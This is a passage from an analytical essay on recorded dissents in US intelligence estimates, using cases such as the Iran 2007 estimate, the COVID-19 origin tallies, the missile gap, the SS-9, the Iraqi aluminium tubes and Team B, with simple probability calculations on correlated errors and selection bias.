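Let σ² be the variance of one analyst's error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two analysts, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The sum of *n* errors has *n* variance terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

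> σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If each analyst's error has variance σ², averaging the estimates of five independent analysts reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.84σ², which makes the five equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent analysts. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. At the same correlation, all 18 US intelligence organisations would be equivalent to 1.23 independent ones.

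The effect on the weapon estimate is large. Suppose the four analysts in the majority have errors correlated at 0.8 because they all read the same informant's reports, while the dissenter worked from import records and is about as reliable as any one of them. The four together then count as about 1.18 independent analysts. Weighting their average of 80 by 1.18 and the dissenter's 20 by 1 gives about 52 per cent, which changes the assessment from "likely" to "roughly even chance". The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration, and the dissenter's separate evidence may be worse than everyone else's. But giving each analyst equal weight also assumes a correlation, usually zero.

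Fingar, the former NIC chairman, defends the American system partly on grounds of independence. In The American Interest he argues that at least two sets of analysts in different organisations examine any important issue, and that reporting to different cabinet secretaries protects them from groupthink and political pressure. This is a good argument about pressure, since a secretary who pressures one agency doesn't control the others. But separate reporting lines protect much less against a bad source, because agencies with different bosses may still rely on the same intercepts and the same informant, and there may be little other evidence about a secret foreign programme.

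### The same judgement with less confidence

In all these examples the analysts disagree about likelihood. They can also agree on the likelihood and differ in confidence.

Suppose two agencies both put the chance of fielding at 80 per cent. The first has seen all the evidence it expects to get. The second is waiting for satellite pictures of a test site. It sees a 75 per cent chance that the pictures will raise its estimate to 95 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that they will lower it to 35 per cent, which averages to its present estimate (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80). If the decision can wait, a policymaker relying on the second agency should probably wait for the pictures, while one relying on the first has no further evidence to wait for.

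The November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme recorded dissent as a difference in confidence levels. CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* recounts that the estimate opened by judging with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The key judgements, reproduced in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*, add in a parenthesis that the Energy Department and the NIC accepted that Iran had stopped certain activities. Citing gaps in the intelligence, the two had "only moderate confidence" that this meant Iran had stopped the entire weapons programme.

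This dissent is narrow but useful. It let policymakers see that the weak point was the step from "these activities stopped" to "everything stopped", and that a single discovery about other activities might change the assessment. Neither body claimed that Iran had a second, hidden programme, or even that one was likely. The parenthesis also shows that the NIC, which managed the drafting, had less confidence in one of the estimate's judgements than the main text expressed. The public version did not describe the gaps.

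Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, complains that critics took "halt" to mean that Iran's whole nuclear effort had stopped, when the finding concerned only the parts specific to weapons. They had seen two and a half pages of a 120-page document. In the previous estimate, in 2005, the agencies had judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because a state can be determined to build a weapon and still pause, but successive "high confidence" statements pointing in different directions were bound to confuse readers.

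In its introduction to the estimate, the National Intelligence Council (2007) pointed to a text box, by then standard in NIEs, on the difference between likelihood and confidence. A National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and later released by ODNI (2024) found that agencies mostly shared the labels high, moderate and low but still used different criteria for them. All put most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. The paper also noted what looked like a habit of defaulting to "moderate".

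When one agency has moderate confidence and another has low confidence, the first may have better evidence or just an easier standard. The difference means more within a single NIE, where every agency has the same text box, than between papers that agencies wrote separately. The university paper describes an earlier attempt to keep likelihood and confidence separate. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using a percentage for likelihood and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment.

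### The COVID-19 tally

Since 2021 the US intelligence community has published several counts of the agencies that think the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal and those that think it began with an accident in laboratory research.

| Assessment | Natural origin | Laboratory or research incident | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
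| June 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | Energy Department and FBI | CIA and one other agency |
| Memo of January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | CIA (low confidence), Energy Department and FBI | Presumably one agency |

The count in ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) came from a 90-day study that the President had requested. It was more informative than most dissents because ODNI also gave each side's reasons in some detail. The side favoring a natural origin stressed that earlier outbreaks had come from animals and that Chinese officials seemed not to have known about the virus in advance. The side favoring a laboratory origin stressed risky work on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. ODNI also listed evidence that would help settle the question, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Every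 agency agreed that both explanations were plausible.

ODNI did not give probabilities. The agencies called one explanation or the other "most likely", which could mean any probability above 50 per cent when there are only two explanations. An agency that puts an animal origin at 55 per cent is much closer to one that puts a laboratory origin at 55 per cent than to one that puts an animal origin at 90 per cent, but the table places the first two in opposite columns.

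The wording made this worse. Four agencies and the NIC assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection "was most likely caused by" an animal. This broke ODNI's rule against putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, and a hurried reader could conclude that these agencies thought an animal origin was unlikely.

The study's methods annex explains much of why the agencies split. In June 2021 analysts from across the community spent two days checking each report against both explanations, and found that most were consistent with both and the rest were not credible. In Bayesian terms, evidence changes an analyst's view only if it is more probable under one explanation than the other. Reports consistent with both can still favour one a little. But if the secret reporting did little to separate them, the agencies' conclusions must have rested largely on their prior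 beliefs about animal outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and on how they read the scientific papers. The number of agencies favouring each explanation would then mostly reflect their starting assumptions.

In a report that Congress required by law, ODNI (2023) named the Energy Department and the FBI as the agencies favouring a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons". It gave no confidence levels for any agency's view of the origin, so its shorter list contained less information than the one from 2021. ODNI did not publish the reasons, which affect how much weight the agreement deserves. Two agencies that reach the same conclusion from separate evidence support it more strongly than two that share an argument, but if each finds the other's argument unconvincing, their agreement is weaker than it looks.

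In January 2025 the CIA changed its position, judging with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. A NIC memo of 17 January 2025 recorded the agencies' updated positions, and ODNI (2026) released it, heavily redacted, in June 2026 after a lawsuit. According to *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by U.S. Right to Know, the group that had sued, the memo attributes the CIA's change to open sources, a second look at old reporting and talks with technical experts. The memo also records that two agencies, whose names are redacted, had changed their confidence in some judgements "because of new reporting". The count of agencies on each side therefore changed because of the CIA's shift, apparently made without new intelligence, but did not reflect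 the two changes that came from new evidence.

From 2021 to 2025 the count went from five against one to five against three, if the NIC is included in the five. If, for illustration, errors are correlated at 0.8 within each camp and independent between camps, five bodies are equivalent to 1.19 independent ones and three are equivalent to 1.15. The original single agency counted as 1. On these assumptions, the two camps had similar weight throughout, and the two additional agencies made little difference.

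There is some direct evidence that sources overlapped. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026), a newsletter article that argues strongly for the laboratory explanation, quotes an October 2023 memo in which the Energy Department explained that it had no authority to collect intelligence on the question and relied on other agencies. The department's view may still deserve extra weight on the science, since it owns national laboratories, but it had no independent raw reporting. Hart also gives the Energy Department's confidence as low and the FBI's as moderate, so the FBI is the only one of the three with more than low confidence. Because the criteria are loose, it is hard to know how much that difference means.

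The tally also records only one position per agency, which can hide disagreement within it. In 2021 ODNI said that analysts at the three undecided agencies were split, with some favouring an animal origin, some a laboratory origin, and some considering the two equally likely. It did not describe splits inside the agencies that had picked a side. The CIA's "undecided" of 2023 may have concealed a fairly lopsided division. Hart (2026), in *Nobody Needed a Bribe*, relates that Jim Erdman, a senior CIA operations officer, testified in May 2026 that six of seven technical experts had favoured a laboratory leak by March 2023. If this one witness's account is right, an official who saw "undecided" would have assumed the analysts had no view, when most of the specialists had one that the agency had not adopted.

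The January 2025 memo is the latest tally to become public, and it treats both explanations as plausible. ODNI has since gone further in its public statements. In June 2026, two days after the date on the letter releasing the memo, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, issued an ODNI press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, that refers to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as an established fact. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) notes that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute, has repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the origins. The press release gives no probability or confidence level for its claim about the origin, and someone who read only its title would not learn that four agencies and the NIC had leaned toward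 a natural origin in the latest published count.

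## What recorded dissents did in assessments of weapons technology

Older disputes about weapons are better tests of dissent than the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, which is still unresolved, because somebody eventually counted the missiles or searched the factories. Those counts and searches showed that the dissenters were sometimes wrong.

### Soviet long-range missiles, 1959–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. US agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would put on launchers, and how soon. They could follow the test flights fairly well, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, and the agencies had not confirmed any launch sites outside the test range.

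Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, set several of the competing forecasts beside the number of launchers that later analysis found:

| Forecast | Main text | Air Force | Army and Navy | State | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of range | high end of range | 4 |
| February 1960, for mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | – | – | 91 |
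| August 1960, for mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 400–700 | 91 |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 75–125 | 4 |
| June 1961, for mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 200–450 | 91 |

Nearly all the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high. The Air Force's first forecast for mid-1963 was seven times the real figure, and the midpoint of the majority's range was more than four times the real figure. The Army and Navy came closest. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a senior CIA official, the two services had expected 50 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA had expected 150 and the Air Force 200. By June 1961 the Army and Navy had lowered their estimate to "a few", which was correct.

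The Air Force dissent depended heavily on a view of Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief accepted that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but rejected the majority's judgement that they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed imminent. In his footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian), he argued that their real objective was "decisive military superiority", and gave the larger force he thought they would need to achieve it.

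The Air Force also had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it had kept largely to itself. The chairman of the interagency missile committee, himself an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the evidence from his own service. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 locations and confirmed only the test range. It rated four others possible and none probable. That should have weakened the dissent, but in August the Air Force raised its mid-1963 forecast from 640 to 700. By June 1961 it was arguing, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), that if some of its suspected areas turned out to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly replace them, a claim that seems hard to refute with any evidence.

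The Army and Navy treated the missing launch sites as evidence. The missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas, depended on railways and used fuel that could not be stored in it for long, so building launchers for it would have been a major undertaking. They thought US intelligence would have noticed. They added that the Soviets normally built a trial launch site at the test range before or during deployment, and signs of one had appeared only in 1960. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army had already complained that setting aside such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

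The strength of the missing launch sites as evidence depends on how likely US intelligence was to spot a site. In June 1961 the majority thought there were probably 10 to 15 operational launch complexes. If US intelligence had a one in four chance of positively identifying each complex, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. With a one in twenty chance, it would be about 60 per cent. The agencies gave no figure for the chance of identifying a complex, and independence is doubtful because one good method of concealment could have hidden every site. CIA's own analysts were uneasy. They calculated that the forecast force would need up to 500,000 construction workers and, according to Parkinson and Potter, could not explain away the lack of any sign of these workers.

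The State Department objected that the estimate left out the largest force the evidence allowed, which it put at 200 launchers in mid-1961. Without that number, it argued, a policymaker could not tell whether the main range was a best guess or a limit. This was a good point about how to write an estimate, even though State's own best guess of 75 to 125 launchers was further from the truth than the majority's.

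The disagreements became more prominent with each estimate. In February 1960 the Air Force dissented in a long footnote to one of the conclusions. In August the agencies printed three illustrative programmes, named the backers of each and added 36 dissenting footnotes. They also estimated that the Soviets could be highly confident of crippling most US bomber bases by about mid-1961 under the Air Force's programme, and by late 1961 under the Director's. For somebody planning the defence of the bases, the dispute over 300 launchers in 1963 therefore made a difference of about half a year. The June 1961 estimate gave each dissenting position its own headed section in the body, with reasons and yearly figures.

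The distribution list for the June estimate included the White House, the National Security Council, the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI. Senators had heard about the split in January 1960, when Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told a hearing that the Air Force expected considerably more missiles, particularly after 1962. Air Force generals also argued their case in public, often with support from influential senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

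The dispute mainly affected the search for evidence. Dulles ordered the agencies to re-examine their evidence together, and the CIA set up a task force of about 30 analysts. Parkinson and Potter also trace the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960 directly to the controversy. Its targets included two suspected launch complexes, but the Soviets shot it down. Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, then supplied much of the evidence that the aircraft had not.

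In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10–25 long-range missile launchers and forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, a range that turned out to include the true figure. The Air Force dissented again. Its statement, printed directly after the conclusions in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and about 250 for mid-1963. These figures were less than half those it had given in June, but they were still much too high.

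### The SS-9 missile in 1969

By 1969 the agencies could count Soviet launchers, and the argument had moved to what the missiles carried. In August 1968 the Soviets had begun testing the SS-9, their largest ICBM, with three warheads. If the three fell in a cluster, they would give a missile defence more to shoot at but would be less effective against a hardened silo than one large warhead. If the Soviets could aim each at a different target, an arrangement called a MIRV, one SS-9 might threaten three American Minuteman silos. The difference mattered to President Nixon's administration, which wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system to defend some of the Minuteman silos.

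Smith (1970) attached extracts from the 1969 estimate to *SS-9 Tests*, a memorandum to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. The Soviets had by then flown seven tests, and in all of them the warheads followed simple ballistic paths after release. But the release mechanism looked more sophisticated than a plain cluster needed. Perhaps the Soviets could adjust the size, shape and direction of the pattern before release, so that each warhead came down near a particular silo. The analysts disagreed about whether very slight variations between tests were deliberate. In the main text, the agencies concluded that they could not say with confidence which system the Soviets were developing.

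The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Navy and the Air Force put their disagreement in a footnote. They found separate targeting the more plausible explanation, for these reasons:

- The SS-9 was the most accurate Soviet ICBM, and the testers seemed to be trying to preserve its accuracy.
- Three warheads of that size would each still be powerful enough to destroy a silo.
- The spread of the impacts was comparable to the spacing of Minuteman silos.

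The dissenters also admitted that the tests had not demonstrated the variations in pattern that the system would need. Their footnote is much better than most. Pulcini describes the main text as reaffirming that the SS-9 was not meant to carry MIRVs, but the released passage is more cautious.

A separate dispute concerned Soviet aims. In 1976, the Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies reported that the draft had also contained a judgement that the Soviets were highly unlikely to try for a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy so many American missiles that the United States could not retaliate effectively. An assistant to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected that this contradicted Laird's public position. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, removed the passage, and the State Department's intelligence bureau restored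 it as a footnote. The conclusions in the extracts Smith sent refer to a State footnote to paragraph 12, presumably this one.

The right to dissent therefore kept the judgement in the September estimate, but readers now saw it as the opinion of one department, State. *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*, a newspaper report from that June preserved by Papers Past, had said the agencies agreed that the Soviet build-up fell short of a first-strike capability. Someone who had only the September estimate could easily have mistaken a more widely supported view for one peculiar to State.

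The footnotes also came too late for the most immediate decision. Laird had already sent Nixon the Pentagon's account of the tests in April, in the *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (1969), and a stamp on the covering note shows that Nixon saw it. In August the Senate narrowly rejected an attempt to block Safeguard, a month before the estimate appeared. Laurence Lynn of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that the text seemed "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". The criticism was harsh, since the evidence was ambiguous, but it shows how a careful main text with several footnotes looked to a busy reader.

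The three-warhead SS-9 did not become a MIRV. The Soviets tested their first true MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them on later missiles from the mid-1970s. In the main text, the agencies had said that a highly accurate system might take that long. The military agencies' footnote was wrong about the SS-9, but not about the direction of Soviet technology.

State's footnote is harder to assess because it concerned Soviet intentions, which cannot be counted. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a later study of Soviet modernisation, concluded that an attack on American missiles would have been so uncertain that even the theoretical ability to attempt one probably could not have brought political gains. This supports State's reasoning but does not prove what Soviet leaders wanted in 1969. The dispute resumed in 1976, when the outside panel known as Team B took the more pessimistic view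 of Soviet intentions.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy as many as 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, each 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across. The tubes could have been meant as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or as bodies for artillery rockets. By the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, they were the main physical evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

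The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, mainly because the alloy seemed too expensive and the manufacturing tolerances too strict for ordinary rockets. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, shared their doubts that the tubes were for rockets. The Energy Department disagreed. Experts at its laboratories who had designed and run centrifuges considered the tubes too narrow and too thick-walled to make good rotors, and they knew that Iraq had earlier used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in an 81-millimetre rocket.

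Energy objected only to the centrifuge explanation for the tubes. On other evidence, it accepted that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted neither conclusion. It had no centrifuge engineers, and wrote that it accepted the judgement of Energy's experts. It added some non-technical points, such as the very large number of tubes and Iraq's unusual carelessness about keeping the purchases secret. State thought Iraq might be pursuing a comprehensive effort to build a nuclear weapon, but that the evidence was inadequate to conclude that it was.

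The agencies printed the two dissents differently. In the Key Judgments at the front, Energy got one sentence in parentheses, stating without reasons that it agreed about the programme but had doubts about the tubes. State got a box of several paragraphs of alternative text at the end of the Key Judgments, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it. An annex contained further technical argument. A reader who stopped at Energy's sentence learned that the department with the centrifuge experts agreed with the majority's conclusion, but had to go on to State's box to learn why those experts doubted the most important evidence for it.

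Few people seem to have read the whole document. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides in charge of the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. White House officials said in July 2003 that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read all of it. The State Department's comment that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in the annex on the tubes, an odd place for it. Bush repeated the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

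A white paper released to the public a few days after the classified estimate stated that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. It said that most specialists thought the tubes were meant for centrifuges, but that "some" believed they were probably for conventional weapons. It did not disclose that the doubters included the government's centrifuge experts. The only trace of the State Department's alternative view of the nuclear programme was the word "most" in "most analysts". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), also criticised the paper for making estimates look like facts by dropping phrases such as "we judge".

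After the invasion, American inspectors found no restarted nuclear weapons programme and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The Senate committee found that the information available before the war had already pointed to rockets. In its 2005 *Report to the President*, the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction was particularly critical of the Army center. The center's analysts had told colleagues that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, although an American rocket used the same alloy and had similarly strict tolerances.

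Congress authorised the use of force about ten days after the agencies issued the estimate. The dissents influenced at least one reader. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time and voted against the war, wrote in The Washington Post in 2005 that the classified version contained vigorous dissents, especially from State and Energy, which the public version did not convey. But the Senate approved the authorisation by 77 votes to 23, and a correct dissent on the tubes might not have changed many more votes even if everybody had read it, because the estimate also stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and no agency dissented from that.

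### Which dissents deserved more weight

Expertise helped identify the right dissenter in 2002 only because it matched the disputed point. The Department of Energy's specialists knew about rotors, and the question was whether a tube would make a good one. In 1960 the Air Force could also claim expertise, since it was building America's own ICBMs, but its forecast depended on what Soviet leaders wanted, and experience with rockets gives no special insight into that. The Army and Navy based more of their argument on the missile's size and the work needed to build its launchers, where engineering knowledge did help.

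A reader should probably ask which premise a dissent depends on and whether the dissenting agency knows more about that premise than the others do. Asking this doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. The military agencies, for example, made a detailed technical argument about the SS-9 that was wrong.

An agency's interests are a less reliable guide to the quality of its dissent than they seem. Price (1980), in *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates*, records the frequent charge that the armed services inflated Soviet strength to support their own budgets, a concern that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower shared. The Air Force's missile forecasts fit the charge. But low forecasts also suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, and Parkinson and Potter describe the 1960 footnotes as serving the short-term interests of the services generally. A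 reader who ignored every self-interested dissent would have rejected the best forecast as well as the worst.

State's record shows the risk of trusting a dissenter's reputation too much. State was right about the tubes in 2002 and said openly whose expertise it was relying on, but its 1961 missile forecast was less accurate than the one in the main text. The Air Force, by contrast, was badly wrong about Soviet missiles, but in the 2002 estimate it correctly doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents.

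Timing seems to have mattered at least as much as wording. A dissent that calls for better evidence is of little use to someone who must decide before anyone can collect it. The missile dispute lasted long enough for the CIA to reorganise its work and for new evidence to arrive. But the SS-9 footnotes came after the Senate vote, and members of Congress had only about ten days to consider the Iraq estimate.

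### How often dissenters are right

These cases cannot show how often dissents prove right, mainly because people tend to remember the ones that did. The dissent over the Iraqi tubes is famous because the majority's mistake contributed to a war. When an agency objects to a judgement that proves correct, hardly anybody writes a history of the objection.

If correct dissents are more likely to become famous than mistaken ones, the famous cases can greatly overstate how often dissents are right. Suppose the agencies record 1,000 dissents, of which 100 are right, and that 20 per cent of the correct dissents become famous but only 1 per cent of the mistaken ones do. There will then be 20 famous correct dissents and 9 famous mistaken ones, so 69 per cent of the famous dissents are right, compared with 10 per cent of all dissents. These numbers are invented, but nobody can calculate the true rate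 from the famous cases without knowing how much more likely a correct dissent is to become famous.

A proper count would need a list of all the dissents, including those in estimates that remain classified, and rules for scoring them. The missile estimates show how much those rules matter. In June 1961 there were three dissenting positions on the current number of launchers. If a dissent counts as right when it was closer than the main text, one of the three was right. Counting agencies instead gives two out of four, because the Army and Navy shared a position. Counting footnotes could give a different result, because an agency might attach several to the same disagreement. State's claim that the Soviets *could* have had as many as 200 launchers is also not clearly wrong just because they had four.

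A dissenting agency's accuracy would also depend on the period. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the estimates of the 1960s generally forecast too few Soviet missiles, especially several years ahead, whereas those of the missile gap had forecast too many. An agency that always dissented on the high side could therefore have gone from badly wrong to often right without improving its methods.

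Marchio notes that the agencies at first checked estimates against later events but eventually stopped. To learn about dissents in particular, they would have to record the main judgement and each dissent as separate forecasts, each with a probability and a date, and score them all when the date arrived. The missile estimates nearly allow this, because every side gave yearly numbers. The Iraq estimate does not, because State declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon, which was a reasonable response to poor evidence but would be very hard to score.

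## Technical committees, rival teams and selected drafting groups

The agencies that dissented over Soviet missiles and Iraqi tubes objected to drafts that every interested agency could review. Officials sometimes give a difficult question to a smaller group instead, such as a committee of specialists, a team of outsiders or a few analysts cleared to see the most secret sources. A dozen people can go into more technical detail than representatives of 18 organisations, but whoever chooses the group's members largely decides which disagreements can arise.

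### Standing technical committees

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) brings together nuclear experts from across the US government. For about half a century, agencies took their disputes over foreign nuclear programmes to the committee, and its members also wrote their own assessments.

At their best, these experts made clear what they did not know. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, assuming some foreign help. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, and said they could not tell whether the five to seven years had already begun. A policymaker could see that they were fairly sure how long the work would take but had little idea when it would start.

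In the dispute over the aluminium tubes, the committee met only once. Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) recount in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* that the CIA sent senior officials its centrifuge theory in April 2001 and that the Energy Department objected the next day. The two agencies then argued for over a year, largely through separate reports. CIA officials say they were the first to ask for the committee's help, in July 2002, but some Energy officials say the CIA had opposed involving it. An Energy expert chaired the committee at the time. More than a dozen experts from both sides met in early August, but sessions planned for later that month and early September did not take place. By then Vice President Cheney had publicly declared that Iraq was again trying to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agencies soon had to produce a National Intelligence Estimate in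 a few weeks.

Two more meetings would probably not have changed the CIA analysts' minds. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already spent hours going through the calculations with the theory's main proponent, without success. But the committee could have written down who disagreed and why before the agencies began the estimate. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had not known how deep the dispute was until September, although Australian analysts had mentioned it in a July assessment.

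The specialists had even less influence once the argument moved to the estimate. According to Barstow and colleagues, Energy's representative at those meetings had been acting head of its intelligence office for only five months. He repeated the department's doubts about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, largely because of reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. Many CIA analysts distrusted those reports. The two agencies agreed on the conclusion while each doubted an important part of the other's evidence. Several senior Energy scientists were stunned. An Energy analyst later gave investigators another reason for the department's position, quoted by the Arms Control Association, which was that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

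Technical experts also agree most easily about what is physically possible. Everybody accepted that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge after enough modification, and the CIA told policymakers about this agreement. But the agreement was very weak evidence of what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

The interagency missile committee had done better in 1960, when its working group reviewed the Air Force's suspected launch sites and rated each one. The ratings did not persuade the Air Force, but they showed other readers of the estimate how weak the service's evidence was. Unlike JAEIC, the missile experts had finished their review before the next estimate, and that was the difference between the two cases.

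### Team A and Team B

By the mid-1970s, some critics of the estimates on Soviet forces wanted more than another footnote, because they thought the method was wrong. Price records that they accused CIA analysts of underestimating Soviet goals because of a "liberal bias". They had some grounds for complaint, since the estimates of the 1960s had generally forecast too few missiles.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for an alternative estimate. According to Pulcini, William Colby persuaded President Ford in 1975 that outside supervision would be inappropriate while that year's estimate was in progress. In 1976 Ford, facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party, gave in. The new Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, asked the advisory board, which had campaigned against the estimates, to appoint the outside reviewers.

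The outsiders were called Team B, and the government analysts who wrote the regular estimate were Team A. Team B's best-known panel, which studied Soviet objectives, included the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, the veteran official Paul Nitze and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Several members were well-known critics of the arms control talks with Moscow. Two other outside panels, on missile accuracy and air defence, drew much less criticism. Both teams had the same intelligence, though Team A's analysts had worked with such material for years and Team B saw the raw data only once. Each team drafted its own report without needing anyone else's agreement.

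Team B delivered its report on 21 December 1976. It claimed that the Soviet Union was already ahead in many fields, including the number and accuracy of its long-range missiles, and was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. The team also went beyond its instructions and attacked how the agencies wrote estimates. It argued that the agencies relied too much on "hard" data, such as missile counts, and therefore emphasised what the Soviets had over what they intended.

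Team B went beyond the hard data in its treatment of submarine detection. The Soviets had done a lot of research on finding submarines by means other than sound, for instance by their wake, but US intelligence had not identified a working system that threatened American missile submarines. Team B found this absence hard to understand given the Soviet effort, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

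They might have, but as with the missing missile sites in 1960, finding nothing was some evidence against a working system. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that the system exists, and that US intelligence would have had an even chance of noticing it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

> (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 18 per cent

Finding no evidence of the system could not make its existence more probable, though it would barely lower the probability if US intelligence would almost certainly have missed the system. Team B needed other evidence, such as reports of a successful trial, to raise the probability. The idea was not absurd, since some Soviet attack submarines carried wake sensors, but no system that could reliably find American missile submarines ever came to light.

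Team B expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. Its main claim, about Soviet objectives, is much harder to check.

Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, was among the officials who praised the exercise for its insights into method, and Pipes defended the team's work in Commentary ten years later. Intelligence officials considered adding an analysis of Soviet "grand strategy" to their work, partly because Team B had made such an impression in Congress. It was reasonable to ask what the Soviet missiles were for, and a footnote to a table of missile numbers is a poor place to discuss that question.

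But the choice of members largely spoiled the experiment. According to Pulcini, many people in the intelligence community blamed the faults in the team's work on its bias and its single look at the raw data. A 1977 Senate Intelligence Committee study confirmed these weaknesses and ended plans for a repeat. In 1966 a White House official had already turned down a similar proposal as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a group that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces in 1957.

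Readers learn very little from the conclusion of a team picked for its views. Suppose a neutral team would report "worse than the estimate" 70 per cent of the time if the threat was worse, and 30 per cent of the time if it was not. For a reader who starts at 50 per cent, that report raises the probability that the threat is worse to 70 per cent. A team of known pessimists might report "worse" 95 per cent of the time if the threat was worse and 85 per cent of the time if it was not. Its report would raise the probability only to 53 per cent. Team B's arguments might still be worth reading, but its disagreement with Team A was weak evidence that Team A was wrong.

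### The 2017 assessment of Russian election interference

On 6 December 2016 President Obama asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, for a comprehensive review of Russian activity in that year's election. The agencies published the results before Obama left office in January. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) reports that John Brennan, then Director of the CIA, settled important parts of the process with the White House before the National Intelligence Council was involved. He told the White House that the CIA would lead the drafting and that only ODNI, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA would coordinate the text.

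CIA analysts had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with the other agencies. Participants met in person once, on 19 December, to go through it line by line. Most first saw the draft and the most sensitive evidence just before the meeting or once they were in the room. The NSA's director wrote to Brennan afterwards that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given.

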